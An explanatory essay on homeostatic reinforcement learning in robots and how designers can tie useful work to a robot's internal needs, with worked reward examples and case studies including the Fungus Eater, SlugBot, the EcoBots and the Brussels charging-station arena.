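# Making a Robot's Work Meet Its Own Needs: Coupling Useful Tasks to Homeostatic Agents

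## Why an agent with needs has no reason to do a job

A homeostatic agent is a robot or simulated creature motivated only by keeping certain internal quantities, such as battery charge or temperature, near set levels. The idea comes from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within the narrow range in which it can live. Engineers have borrowed it for machines that must look after themselves for long periods without human help. Such a machine can be very good at staying in working order and still do nothing for its owner. Coupling means arranging the machine's surroundings so that doing a useful job also restores whatever it is short of.

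Many homeostatic agents today learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, after each step. From these rewards it learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The algorithm maximises the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. In the standard theory, the designer decides beforehand what earns a reward, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a designer who wants clean floors gives the agent a reward for clean floors. This is a task reward, which a purely homeostatic agent does not have.

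### Taking the reward from the body

*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) proposed that reward should come from the agent's internal state. It built on the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, in which food reinforces a hungry rat's behaviour because it meets a need.

An internal variable, in this theory, is any quantity inside the agent that it has to regulate. The set point is the level of that variable that is best for the agent, and the deficit is how far the variable lies below it. The drive, D, turns the distances of all the internal variables from their set points into one number:

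D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of variable i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the curve. With both constants at 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. It is zero when every variable sits at its set point, and it grows in every direction away from there. Drive-reduction reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

r = D(now) − D(next)

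An example is a delivery robot with a single internal variable, its battery charge, and a set point of 80 per cent. Its drive is the square of the charge's distance from the set point, divided by 100 to keep the figures small. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses a squared drive for some of its simulated agents. Each event below changes the robot's charge by ten percentage points.

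| Event | Charge (%) | D(now) | D(next) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges when low | 40 → 50 | 16 | 9 | +7 |
| Charges when nearly full | 70 → 80 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Charges past the set point | 80 → 90 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Delivers a parcel, starting full | 80 → 70 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Delivers a parcel, starting low | 50 → 40 | 9 | 16 | −7 |

The same ten points of charge are worth seven times as much to the robot at 40 per cent as at 70, and past the set point they do harm. Animals show a similar pattern. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, cite experiments in which rats worked harder for food the longer they had gone without it. They also proved that an agent that discounts the future and maximises this reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points.

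The theory is appealing because it bases reward on the agent's own physiological stability. Keramati and Gutkin complain that behaviourist accounts of learning are circular because they say that animals seek reward, then define reward as whatever animals seek. Physiological stability avoids this circularity because an experimenter can observe it. Yoshida and colleagues apply the argument to robots, which they expect to learn to meet several needs "without relying on an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". Such a robot gets its feedback from its own battery gauge and thermometer, in any building, without anyone scoring it.

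The claim is slightly too strong for a machine. Evolution gave animals their set points, but an engineer chose the machine's 80 per cent and the shape of its curve. Still, the approach saves work, because nobody has to define success for each new activity once the body exists.

### What the robot does with a free charger

The last two rows of the table show the drawback of this formula. Delivering a parcel affects the result only through the charge the robot uses. The formula has no term for the delivery itself, and it would have none for cleaning floors or caring for patients either.

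Suppose the robot stands on a charger that holds its battery at 80 per cent whether or not it works. Its drive stays at zero, so every step brings a reward of zero. If it leaves to deliver a parcel and comes straight back, it loses 1 on the way out and regains 1 on the charger. The gain comes a step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it counts for only 0.9, and the round trip is worth −0.1. Staying put is worth 0, which is the most the robot can get from this starting point, so the best policy is to stay at the charger for good. Without the discount, the trip is worth exactly zero, and the robot has no preference between working and standing still.

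Yoshida and Man tested a version of the idea that a robot would act if it could see that somebody needed something. Their simplest simulation is modelled on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. It has two agents. One, the Possessor, has the food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it across. The other, the Partner, can only receive food. At each step, a well-fed agent has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

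When the Possessor's reward came from its own energy alone, it rarely passed any food, and training did not make the runs longer. Giving it a direct reading of the Partner's energy made little difference. Passing became frequent only when the researchers added the Partner's drive, at half weight, to the Possessor's own. This link between the two drives is the coupling in their title, and it changes the agent while leaving its surroundings the same. They found the same dependence in two larger simulations where agents moved about. These are all toy worlds, but the logic of the smallest one doesn't depend on its size. When only its own energy counts, eating is always the Possessor's best move, because every pass exposes it to a risk of hunger that eating would have removed. A hospital robot with a drive built only on its own battery would be in the same position, even if it had an excellent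 sensor for patients' distress.

Giving the agent more needs does not make it more useful either. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that had to keep itself charged while it attended to "another task", which was warming itself under a lamp. The experimenters chose the settings so that it had to recharge before it could finish warming. This was a fair test of whether it could balance the two, and it could. But temperature was another internal variable, so the robot was dividing its time between two of its own needs.

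### The Fungus Eater

A much older thought experiment separates the robot's need from its job. In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed that his colleagues stop studying memory or perception in isolation and study a whole creature, even a simple one, that had to manage by itself. His example was the Solitary Fungus Eater, a robot alone on a distant planet with orders to collect uranium ore. It has arms, a way to move around, a Geiger counter to find the ore and a store of fungus, which grows on the planet and is its only fuel. Everything it does, including thinking, uses up fungus, and it dies if the store runs out. Its reward increases with the amount of ore it collects.

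*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) gives the fullest account of how Toda valued uranium ore and fungus. Ore has absolute utility, in proportion to its amount. Fungus has only "induced" utility, because it fuels the robot to collect ore. A homeostatic agent would value fungus because it lowers the agent's drive, and would value ore only if ore led to fungus, which it doesn't on Toda's planet. A homeostatic Fungus Eater would therefore stay at the nearest good patch of fungus and collect no ore.

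Toda left it unclear why the robot should value ore. As Wawerla notes, he meant human volunteers to steer the robot by remote control, and in the story he paid them according to the ore they brought in. For the robot on its own, he simply assigned the ore some utility. The same problem arose when people started building Fungus Eaters. *The “Fungus Eater Approach” to Emotion* (Pfeifer, 1994) used robots named after Toda's to study where emotions might come from. One of them learned to avoid obstacles and reach a goal, but it had no energy supply to maintain, and by Wawerla's account Pfeifer remarked that "there is no need for it to do anything".

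To supply the missing incentive, Pfeifer introduced unemployment. The Fungus Eater loses its job if its rate of ore collection falls below a threshold that the owner sets. This would give a person a reason to work, but Wawerla points out that it assumes unemployment is bad in the robot's own system of values. For a homeostatic agent, unemployment would be bad only if it cut off the fungus.

### Self-sufficiency and usefulness

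Part of the confusion comes from the word "task", which describes what somebody wants from a machine. Giving that description to a homeostatic agent does not give it a need. Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter on robots and animals as whole agents, call a task an "observer-based attribution" and write that animals don't have tasks. An observer who watches ants carry food to a nest describes this as "collecting food", though the ants may hold no representation of it. Similarly, the owner of a robot lawnmower wants short grass, can think of no other way to get it, and so calls the task "mowing", though the machine may only have a few reactions to edges and obstacles.

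Self-sufficiency, by contrast, is a fact about the agent and its environment. Wawerla defines a self-sufficient agent as one that meets its demand for every essential resource at every moment, over a long period, in a given environment. He separates this from autonomy, which is about how much outsiders can control the agent. The Mars rovers supply their own solar power, but they move only when mission control tells them to. By his definition, a solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer is self-sufficient "in the most trivial way", even though it could be completely useless.

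Pfeifer and Scheier define self-sufficiency more broadly. Their example is a robot that collects empty soda cans. If it charges for too long, more cans pile up than it could ever clear, even if it spent every free minute on them. They call this an irrecoverable deficit and conclude that the robot is not self-sufficient, even though its battery is full. The deficit is in the tidiness of the office, which matters to the people who work there but is not one of the robot's internal variables. Their definition treats the owner's losses as if the robot bore them too. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to know whether the whole arrangement works, but it obscures the question of why the robot would ever leave the charging station. Wawerla's narrower definition keeps that question visible, and he says bluntly that, for the owner, the job is the only reason the robot exists.

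One way to close the gap is for the designer to add a task reward. In the battery example, any reward above 0.1 for a parcel makes the round trip from the charger worth taking on a full battery. The figure is hard to choose because it sets how much of the robot's charge a parcel is worth. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, ran into a similar problem when they gave a simulated robot a second source of reward, a fixed amount of "pleasure" at each place where it could recharge. The pleasure changed what the robot learned, but the robot ignored it when survival was at risk. A robot might also ignore a modest task reward whenever its battery is low.

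A homeostatic robot that never leaves its charger is one extreme. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) model the other, a robot that earns reward only by working and recharges only so that it can work more. Both the robot and its owner are "indifferent to the lifespan of the robot", which they call a key difference between robots and animals. If the work loses value quickly enough, as in a rescue, the best plan is to work until the battery is dead instead of returning to the charger.

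The designer can instead leave the agent's reward alone and change its environment. A homeostatic agent's behavior depends heavily on what it must do to get what it needs. Yoshida and colleagues report that simulated agents learn to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because the food is somewhere else and they must reach it. They get no reward for walking itself. In the same way, an agent might learn to make deliveries if its charger supplied current only after each one. The roboticist Luc Steels, who asked why a robot would ever leave its charger, tried an arrangement of this kind in Brussels.

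## What counts as coupling work to a need, and the forms it takes

A job is coupled to a need when doing the job changes something in the world, and that change restores one of the agent's internal variables, such as its battery charge. The agent's drive function stays unchanged. The job must cause the restoration, because charge that would have arrived anyway gives the agent no reason to work.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot, whose set point is 80 per cent, locks the charger, and each delivery unlocks it for long enough to add 30 points. A delivery that starts at 50 per cent still brings a reward of −7. One step later, the charger lifts the robot from 40 to 70 per cent, so the drive falls from 16 to 1 and the reward is +15. With a discount factor of 0.9, this counts as 13.5, so the whole job is worth +6.5. Standing still is worth 0 if the robot uses no charge while idle. Delivering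 is therefore the better choice under the same reward formula that kept the robot on its free charger.

The owner made five choices to get this result: which resource the work restores, what event releases it, how much the robot gets, how long the robot waits for it, and whether the robot can get it any other way. A poor choice on any of them can undo the coupling. If the charger opened seven steps after the delivery instead of one, the job would be worth only about +0.2. At eight steps it would be worth about −0.5, and the robot would do better to stand still. An unlocked socket in the corridor that charged the robot from 50 to 80 per cent in a single step would be worth +9, more than delivering the parcel.

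### Work that is also a meal

In a natural coupling, the work itself yields the resource, so no device has to check the work and supply the resource in return. A barn cat that lives on mice is a familiar example. In the late 1990s, roboticists at the University of the West of England in Bristol set out to build a machine that would get its energy from slugs.

*SlugBot* (Kelly, Holland and Melhuish, 2000) described a robot predator that would live free on farmland and ferment the slugs it caught into biogas, its "sole source of energy". *Towards real autonomy* (Kelly, 1999) explained that slugs were chosen as prey because they are slow, plentiful and destructive to crops. UK farmers were spending more than $32 million a year on buying and spreading slug poison, so by feeding itself the robot would also have helped control a costly pest.

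*Towards True Robot Autonomy*, the University of the West of England's web page for the project, describes a plan for one or more robots to hunt slugs at night, carry them to a digester and draw power from it. The digester would stay in one place because the fermenting equipment was too heavy to drag across soft ground. Each robot would scan the ground with a camera on a 1.5-metre arm. Under red light, slugs show up brightly against dark leaves, but so do stones. To tell them apart, the software drew a square box around each bright patch and measured how much of the box the patch filled. A slug is long and thin and fills little of the box, while a stone fills most of it.

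SlugBot never ran on energy from slugs. By the end of the project, in May 2001, the prototype could find slugs and "almost collect" them in laboratory tests with a plastic slug. It had no navigation, so it could not have found its way back to a digester. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* describes breaking down animal protein and fat as an unsolved problem for the robot. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* gives a more favorable account of the arm, reporting that it caught slugs well enough, but adds that the combustor and methane fuel cell were never going to produce enough energy.

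Even if the system had worked, a robot that caught nothing could have run on the slugs that other robots brought to the shared digester, unless something kept track of what each robot contributed.

The Bristol group then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode. EcoBot-I ran on refined sugar, crept towards a light and, according to The Engineer, was eventually poisoned by its own by-products. For EcoBot-II, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (*Energetically autonomous robots*, 2006) put one dead fly into each of eight fuel cells. They burned other flies in a calorimeter and measured 88 joules a fly, or 701 joules for all eight. In the long test with air-breathing cells, the robot got 9.5 joules out of this over 264 hours, an efficiency of 1.35 per cent and an average power of about ten millionths of a watt. It covered about two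 metres in those eleven days, standing still most of the time while its capacitors charged. The abstract mentions a burst of activity about every 14 minutes, but the results for this test list 150 moves, or one every hour and three-quarters.

EcoBot-II also had a job. At each burst it measured the temperature and radioed the reading to a computer. This used energy but brought none in, because people had put the flies in by hand. The job was therefore not coupled to the robot's need for energy, and the same was true of Toda's Fungus Eater, which had its ore in one place and its fungus in another.

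EcoBot-III came closer. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues built it to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste (*EcoBot-III*, 2010), and it ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure. It carried 48 fuel cells and moved along a track between a feeding point and a water point. It used one per cent of the energy in its food, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010), and during that week it did little except gather food to keep itself running. Whether this was work depends on the food. Water companies want to get rid of partly treated sewage, and the group hoped to send such robots through sewers to clear blockages. Wessex Water, the company that took an interest, arranged to install a trial stack of the fuel cells in its treatment works, where they could consume waste without a robot to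 carry them.

Low power is still the obstacle for robots that run on microbial fuel cells. *Bioinspired robots can foster nature conservation*, a 2023 review, lists low output and the need for nutrient-rich liquid food among their problems. *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*, from 2025, still gives the three EcoBots as its main examples. The EcoBots are also weak evidence about motivation. EcoBot-II steered towards light because its designers had wired two light sensors to its motors, and it had no drive that it could learn to reduce. The experiments tested whether waste can power a robot, but not whether a robot's need for energy can lead it to do useful work.

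### Locked chargers and credits

Most jobs, such as delivering parcels or cleaning windows, produce nothing a robot could live on. The designer then needs a gated coupling, in which a device or a person releases the resource after registering the work. The delivery robot's locked charger is one example, and the robots in Steels's Brussels laboratory had to work for their electricity in a similar way. A gate can tie almost any job to almost any need, but it requires a checker to determine whether the robot has done the work. Because the checker responds to a sign of the work, it can be wrong, as when a weight sensor on a doorstep registers a brick as a parcel.

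In a priced coupling, the robot earns credits for work and spends them on the resource it needs. For example, the delivery robot might earn three credits for a parcel and pay one credit for every ten points of charge. It could then work while there were parcels and recharge when it ran low. The owner could also pay more for urgent parcels without rebuilding the charger. The resource need not be electricity. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, programs receive extra processor time for performing certain logical operations.

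The credits should have no set point. They matter to the robot only because they buy charge. If the designer gave the credit balance its own ideal level, the robot would have a reason to earn even beside a free charger, but only because the designer had changed its drive.

In their 1993 book *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, the zoologist David McFarland and Tom Bösser applied the idea of a price to a robot's whole existence. They treated the market as the robot's habitat. A robot persists where customers find it worth its price and upkeep, just as an animal persists where its way of life brings in at least as much as it uses up. A roboticist who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education (*Tin men in pinnies*, 1995) complained that the comparison with evolution "takes us nowhere".

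That is harsh, since the comparison does explain why shops sell few useless robots, but it does not explain why a particular robot would leave its charger. McFarland, in *The point of view of a zoologist*, writes of "selective pressures (or market forces)" that act on successive versions of a system. If customers dislike a model, the maker changes it or stops selling it. But each machine already in a customer's home gets the same current whatever its owner thinks of it. The market would act as a coupling only if the income reached the individual machine as something it needs, as it would for a software agent that pays its own running costs.

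In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) make a related complaint about earlier simulations in which a designer's fitness function removed the weaker agents, but the agents had no access to this fact. Man and colleagues wanted the consequences of good and bad work to reach the machine while it was running.

### A network that feeds on digits

Nearly all of this research is about energy. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, a 2022 review, found few studies of other needs, such as a safe motor temperature. Man and colleagues chose an unusual need, a neural network's ability to learn.

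Their network classified small images of handwritten digits. Its internal variable was its learning rate, which sets how far each correction changes the network. A low rate makes the network slow to learn anything new, and a high rate makes it soon overwrite what it has learned. The researchers set digits 0 to 4 to lower the rate and 5 to 9 to raise it. Once every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To choose, it tested two copies of itself on the last hundred images, one with its current learning rate and one with the rate it predicted after ingesting the digit. It ingested the digit if the second copy classified more images correctly.

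To test the homeostatic network in a changing world, the researchers periodically picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. They compared it with one network whose learning rate was fixed and another whose rate wandered at random, running each twenty times. With no swaps the fixed rate was best, and up to about ten swaps per pass through the data the homeostatic network was only slightly behind. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every hundred images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. It also recovered quickly when stable periods gave way to rapid change, though it tended to keep its high learning rate after stability returned. Results were similar on images of clothing.

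According to the paper, the network had its own "skin in the game": a wrong label leads it to mispredict how the digit will affect it, so accuracy is in its own interest. The published pseudocode supports this explanation less well than the paper's description does. In the pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the label the network gave, not the digit in the image. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets the increase it expected from an 8, so the mistake does not harm the network at that moment. It needs only an occasional label from each half of the range to steer its learning rate up or down.

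The network also learned to classify through ordinary supervised training, receiving the correct label for every image and correcting itself whether or not it had ingested anything. Its need had no level independent of the job, since the best learning rate was the one that gave the most correct answers. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its own learning rate by rehearsal. The researchers did not run a comparison network that rehearsed in the same way with no digits to ingest, which would have shown how much the vulnerability added. They also did not compare their method with the standard algorithms that adapt learning rates.

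### Task rewards, battery limits and altered drives

Several other arrangements also produce a robot that works and recharges. An easy way to tell them apart is to give the robot unlimited free charge and see whether its deliveries change.

| Arrangement | What the designer changes | What the robot does when charge is free |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | The charger | Stops delivering |
| Task reward | The reward | Keeps delivering |
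| Battery limit on a robot with a task reward | The charge levels it may reach | Delivers with fewer interruptions |
| Altered drive | The drive | Delivers as long as the customer's need counts |

A task reward gives the parcel value in the robot's calculation, and the charger plays no part in it. A battery limit adds a rule, for example that the charge must never fall below 20 per cent. Recharging under this rule takes time away from the work, though it can look like a need because the robot will break off a delivery to do it. McFarland and Bösser's design for a house-cleaning robot worked this way. As Times Higher Education describes it, the robot divided its time between its battery, the dishes, the floors and the windows. Under a coupling, the robot would recharge by washing the dishes.

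Altering the drive is the easiest of these to mistake for a coupling, partly because Yoshida and Man call their version of it "homeostatic coupling". In their food-sharing experiment, half of the Partner's drive was added to that of the Possessor, the agent with the food. Each agent's own drive was about 0.05 when it was well fed and 3.0 when it was hungry. If a well-fed Possessor passes the food to a hungry Partner, the Partner's drive falls by 2.9, which lowers the Possessor's total by about 1.5. The Possessor also has a one in ten chance of going hungry, which raises its own drive by 0.3 on average. If it eats the food instead, neither drive changes. Over one step, passing is therefore better for the Possessor than eating by about 1.2, but it would be worse by 0.3 if the Partner's drive were not included.

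Seeing the Partner's state made a difference only when the Possessor also shared the Partner's drive. A Possessor that shared the drive but could not see the Partner's state passed food very often and kept the Partner oversupplied. One that could also see the state passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry.

In a harder version, the food was at one end of a five-space corridor and the Partner at the other. The Possessor could no longer read the Partner's energy directly. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to the Partner. When it used the Partner's inferred energy only as information, runs lasted about 350 steps on average, compared with 333 for a Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food. When the inferred hunger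 entered the Possessor's drive instead, the average rose to 2,147 steps, and with both it reached as much as 2,812. A third simulation, in which either agent could have an accident and lie immobile until the other fed it, showed the same pattern.

The Possessor got nothing in return for the food it gave away in these worlds. To turn the experiment into a coupling, the researchers would have to restore the Possessor's original drive, lock up its food and build a hatch that fed it after each pass. The Possessor would then pass food even to a full Partner, because it would still be fed for doing so, and would have no reason to pass any once it was full itself. The altered drive avoids both problems, but the designer has to be able to rewrite the agent's drive and give the agent some information about the other's state.

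### The robot vacuum

A household robot vacuum cleans the floor, returns to its dock and recharges. These events happen in the same order as in a coupling, but the cleaning doesn't cause the recharge. The vacuum would recharge just the same if it drove around with its brushes off. The owner could make recharging depend on cleaning by fitting a dock that unlocked only when the dust container had gained weight. That would be a gated coupling if the vacuum also had a drive to reduce, but most vacuums only follow a cleaning program.

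Ioannis Ieropoulos, who led the later EcoBot work, has suggested something closer to a natural coupling. In Robohub's *Robot stomachs* (2021), he imagines a vacuum that picks up food scraps in the kitchen and runs on them, though he says this is "a few steps down the line". EcoBot-II produced far too little energy for this. The 9.5 joules it got from eight flies in eleven days would run a 30-watt vacuum for about a third of a second.

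He thinks it is simpler to leave the charging dock where it is and connect it to the toilet or kitchen sink, so that fuel cells in the dock make electricity from wastewater. This would take the robot off the household's electricity supply, but it would not couple cleaning to charging, because the wastewater would flow and the dock would charge the robot even on days when it cleaned nothing.

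## The Brussels robots that had to work for their electricity

In the 1990s Luc Steels and David McFarland built an arena at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel where small robots shared one charging station and had to knock against boxes repeatedly to keep it supplied with electricity. It is the clearest example anyone has built and run of coupling a robot's work to its own needs. They modelled the robots on the light-seeking "tortoises" that Grey Walter made in 1949, which drove themselves into a hutch to recharge.

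The copies soon did the same, which left them with nothing else to do. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels asks why a robot would leave the charging station if staying there "guaranteed eternal life". He and McFarland decided to change the arena so that staying in the station no longer guaranteed a robot's survival.

### Lamps on the same supply

The robots were made of Lego, with two motors, a battery, touch and light sensors, and a rod on top that drew current when it touched the charging station. A steady flow of energy entered the arena, and at first all of it was available to the station. The experimenters then added boxes containing lamps that drew on the same supply. Steels (1995) explains in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* that when every lamp was fully on, too little energy remained for the robots to recharge.

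A robot could get more energy to the station by knocking against a box. The knocks dimmed the box's lamp, so it drew less current. The lamp then slowly came back on, so the robot had to return. Steels called the lamps "competitors" and sometimes "parasites".

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 watts flow into the arena and four lamps draw 2 watts each, leaving 2 watts for the charging station. A robot that puts out three of the lamps raises the station's share to 8 watts. If the lamps recover within a minute, most of the gain is gone by the time the robot has docked. If they take an hour, one round of knocking may provide enough energy for several recharges. Steels writes in the magazine Cabinet that the experimenters adjusted both how much energy the lamps used and how quickly they began using it again. Together, these two settings determined how much work the robots had to do.

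The experimenters chose settings at which a single robot could not survive, because it needed another robot to keep the lamps down while it charged. In *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (1994), Steels explains that one robot might otherwise stay on the charger while the other worked until its battery ran out. If neither could survive alone, each would have an interest in letting the other charge. The paper also reports that the finished system worked with one robot as well as with two, so this mutual dependence probably came from the settings, not the basic design.

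### How box-pushing came about

The robots ran several simple behaviours at once, none of them written for pushing boxes, and the motors received the sum of their effects. One behaviour turned the robot towards the lamps' light, and another made it back off and turn whenever a bumper touched something.

Two behaviours, driving towards light and backing away after a collision, were enough to make a robot dim the lamps. The robot drove towards a lit box, hit it and backed away, then turned towards the lamp and hit the box again. It repeated this until the lamp was too dim to attract it, then wandered off. The program did not specify how many times to hit a box, and Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem*, a web page about the project, notes that the robots therefore adapted automatically to the strength of each lamp. The same behaviours also brought the robots into position at the charging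 station. A robot heading for the station's light usually hit the side, backed off and tried again, and it was in place after one or two attempts.

Two internal quantities set how strongly the robot was drawn to each kind of light. One rose as the battery ran down and increased the robot's attraction to the charging station. The other rose when the station was low on energy and the robot still needed more. It increased the robot's attraction to the lamps, then fell as the robot knocked them out. Neither quantity suppressed the other, so a robot on its way to the station might still stop to push a box it passed.

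In the 1994 version, leaving the charger required no decision either. Incoming current cancelled the robot's default command to drive forward. As the battery filled, it drew less current, so the command took effect again and the robot drove out. The robot also drove out if the lamps took so much energy that the current fell.

The designers had already made the lamps attractive to the Brussels robots, which limits what we can conclude about motivation from the experiment. A robot that learned from drive-reduction reward would have to discover that hitting a box now brings more charge later. This is hard to discover because hitting a box uses energy immediately, while the benefit comes only at the next recharge and may go to another robot. *Discovering the competitors* (Steels, 1996) studied this problem in a model of the arena, where a robot had to discover that it needed to fight the lamps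 to survive. The method generated variations in the robot's control processes and tested them.

### Learning how much to work

What the physical robots did learn was how much to push. Steels thought it impossible to calculate this beforehand, because nobody could predict how the batteries would behave or how long a robot would take to reach the station from a given spot. He gave each robot a "work" parameter, which set how eagerly it went for the boxes, and a rule for changing it:

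- If the robot's battery is full and the station still has energy left, lower the parameter slightly.
- If the station runs short while the robot is charging, raise it.

For a robot on its own, this works like a thermostat. If it pushes too little, it recharges poorly and pushes more next time, and if it pushes too much, it leaves energy in the station and then pushes less. It settles near the least work that keeps it supplied.

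The rule also shows that the robot's work was really coupled to its need for energy. With unlimited free charge, every recharge would have ended with energy left over, so the work parameter would have fallen after each cycle and the robot would have pushed less and less.

Andreas Birk, who also worked on the arena, extended the idea of learning from the battery. He measured a robot's efficiency by its energy over a whole cycle of work and recovery. That measure is too slow for a robot still learning not to drive into walls, so he added a faster signal, which he compared to pain, based on short-term changes in energy use. Using both signals, a real robot learned to avoid obstacles and find its way to the charger.

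A battery reading is a convenient measure of performance because the robot can take it without help. But it measures the robot's own work only if the energy the robot receives depends on that work, and this stopped being true once two robots used the same station.

### One robot does twice the work

With two robots in the arena, one charged while the other pushed boxes. When the pusher ran low on power, it drove to the station and shoved the other out, and they swapped roles. Each robot adjusted its own work parameter by the rule above. Steels expected them to end up sharing the work equally, and they often came close.

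Sometimes, though, one robot pushed boxes for about twice as long as the other, even though both had the same hardware and software. The robot that pushed more barely got enough energy to continue, while its partner roamed the arena and pushed a box only now and then.

This happens because each robot's work supplies energy to the other. If robot A pushes a little less, B finds less energy at the station and raises its work parameter. B's extra pushing leaves more energy for A, so A lowers its parameter, and B finds even less the next time.

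The numbers in this example are invented. Each robot gets exactly enough energy if its partner makes 12 pushes while it charges. If it gets more, it plans one push fewer for its next turn, and if it gets less, it plans one more. Pushing takes energy, so a robot can make at most twice as many pushes as its partner has just made for it. Both robots start by planning 12 pushes, but in the first round robot A slips and makes only 11.

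| Round | A's pushes | What B finds at the station | B's pushes | What A finds at the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Too little | 13 | Energy left over |
| 2 | 11 | Too little | 14 | Energy left over |
| 3 | 10 | Too little | 15 | Energy left over |
| 4 | 9 | Too little | 16 | Energy left over |
| 5 | 8 | Too little | 16 (its limit) | Energy left over |
| 6 | 7 | Too little | 14 (its limit) | Energy left over |
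| 7 | 6 | Too little | 12 (its limit) | Exactly enough |
| 8 | 6 | Too little | 12 (its limit) | Exactly enough |

By round 5, B is too short of energy to push more. A keeps cutting back, which weakens B further, until B's pushes supply exactly what A needs and A stops changing. B remains short of energy and can't work harder, although its rule calls for it. The two-to-one ratio comes from the limit chosen for this example. In the arena it would have depended on the batteries and the lamps. Steels gives the same reason why the decline has to stop: if B had to do much more, it would die, and A would die with it.

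The learning rule corrects mistakes that the robots make together. If both push too much, both find energy left over and cut back. However, the rule enlarges any difference between them. Steels describes the even split as stable too, but the feedback loop alone would not keep it stable, since even one missed push sets off the slide in the example. Something in the arena must have kept small slips from growing. Perhaps the robots changed their parameters only when the surplus or shortage was big enough to measure.

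The evidence for this is thin. Steels tells the story in both *Intelligence with Representation* and Cabinet, but he doesn't say in either how many runs there were or how many ended unequally. The mechanism is simple enough to check on paper, and I would not expect a better-documented version to overturn it.

 

In Cabinet, Steels concludes that in human societies, large inequalities tend to develop even when everyone tries to divide work fairly. That claim goes well beyond the evidence from two Lego robots. His robots were not trying to be fair, since each reacted only to the energy it found and could not tell how much the other had worked.

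The imbalance also makes battery level a poor measure of performance. In round 8 of the example, A recharges fully after 6 pushes while B is still low on energy after 12, so A looks like the better worker if judged by its battery.

### Free-riding on a shared supply

Robots can get in each other's way at a charger even when none of them has to work for the electricity. In *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics*, Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul tested three robots that shared one station and wandered about when they weren't charging. A minute of charging gave about five minutes of running time, so one station could supply all three, but robots that kept trying to dock blocked the others. The researchers got the robots to take turns by having any robot that could not see the station leave and try again later.

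Taking turns would not have solved the problem in Brussels, where the energy in the station depended on how much the robots had pushed. A robot could wait its turn and still recharge with energy that came from its partner's work. The wiring passed on the energy saved by each dimmed lamp, regardless of which robot had dimmed it.

Birk and his colleague Julie Wiernik analysed the arena as an N-player prisoner's dilemma, a game in which every player does better by contributing less, whatever the others do, but all do worse if nobody contributes. In their version, which Birk (2001) describes in *Learning to Trust*, each robot chooses how much to invest, from nothing to the maximum. The robots divide the resulting profit equally, regardless of how much each invested.

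In another example with invented numbers, ten robots can each spend up to 10 units of energy on pushing, and every unit spent frees 3 units for the group.

| What the robots do | Net gain for a robot that works | Net gain for a robot that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten work | +20 | – |
| Nine work | +17 | +27 |
| One works | −7 | +3 |
| None works | – | 0 |

A robot that spends 1 unit of energy on work gets back only 0.3, its tenth of the 3 units freed. If each unit spent frees b units, shared equally among N robots, working is good for the group when b is above 1 and bad for the individual when b is below N. With only two robots, the worker in this example would get back 1.5 units for each unit spent and would have no reason to stop. But the Brussels pair did not divide the energy equally at each moment. While one pushed, the other was on the charger, so much of the benefit went to the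 partner.

Birk reports that he and Wiernik found a successful strategy for this game and called it "justified snobism". A robot that uses it invests slightly more than the group's average from the previous round if it at least broke even in that round, and exactly the average if it lost energy. A group of such robots raises its contributions step by step as long as the robots at least break even. If one robot contributes nothing, the average falls, and the others lower their contributions instead of making up the difference. Under the Brussels learning rule, by contrast, a robot works harder when its partner does less.

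Birk then simulated 100 agents that played in groups of ten, with 50 games before each regrouping. Each agent could choose among several strategies, including justified snobism and contributing nothing, and came to prefer those that had worked well. Agents also displayed labels and learned which labels to trust when groups formed. Cooperation grew but occasionally broke down. When nearly everyone was contributing, an agent that happened to try free-riding did very well and kept doing it, and others discovered this too. As free-riders became common, free-riding became less rewarding, and cooperation recovered. Cooperation had been stable in his earlier evolutionary experiments, where each agent had one fixed strategy and bad strategies could die out.

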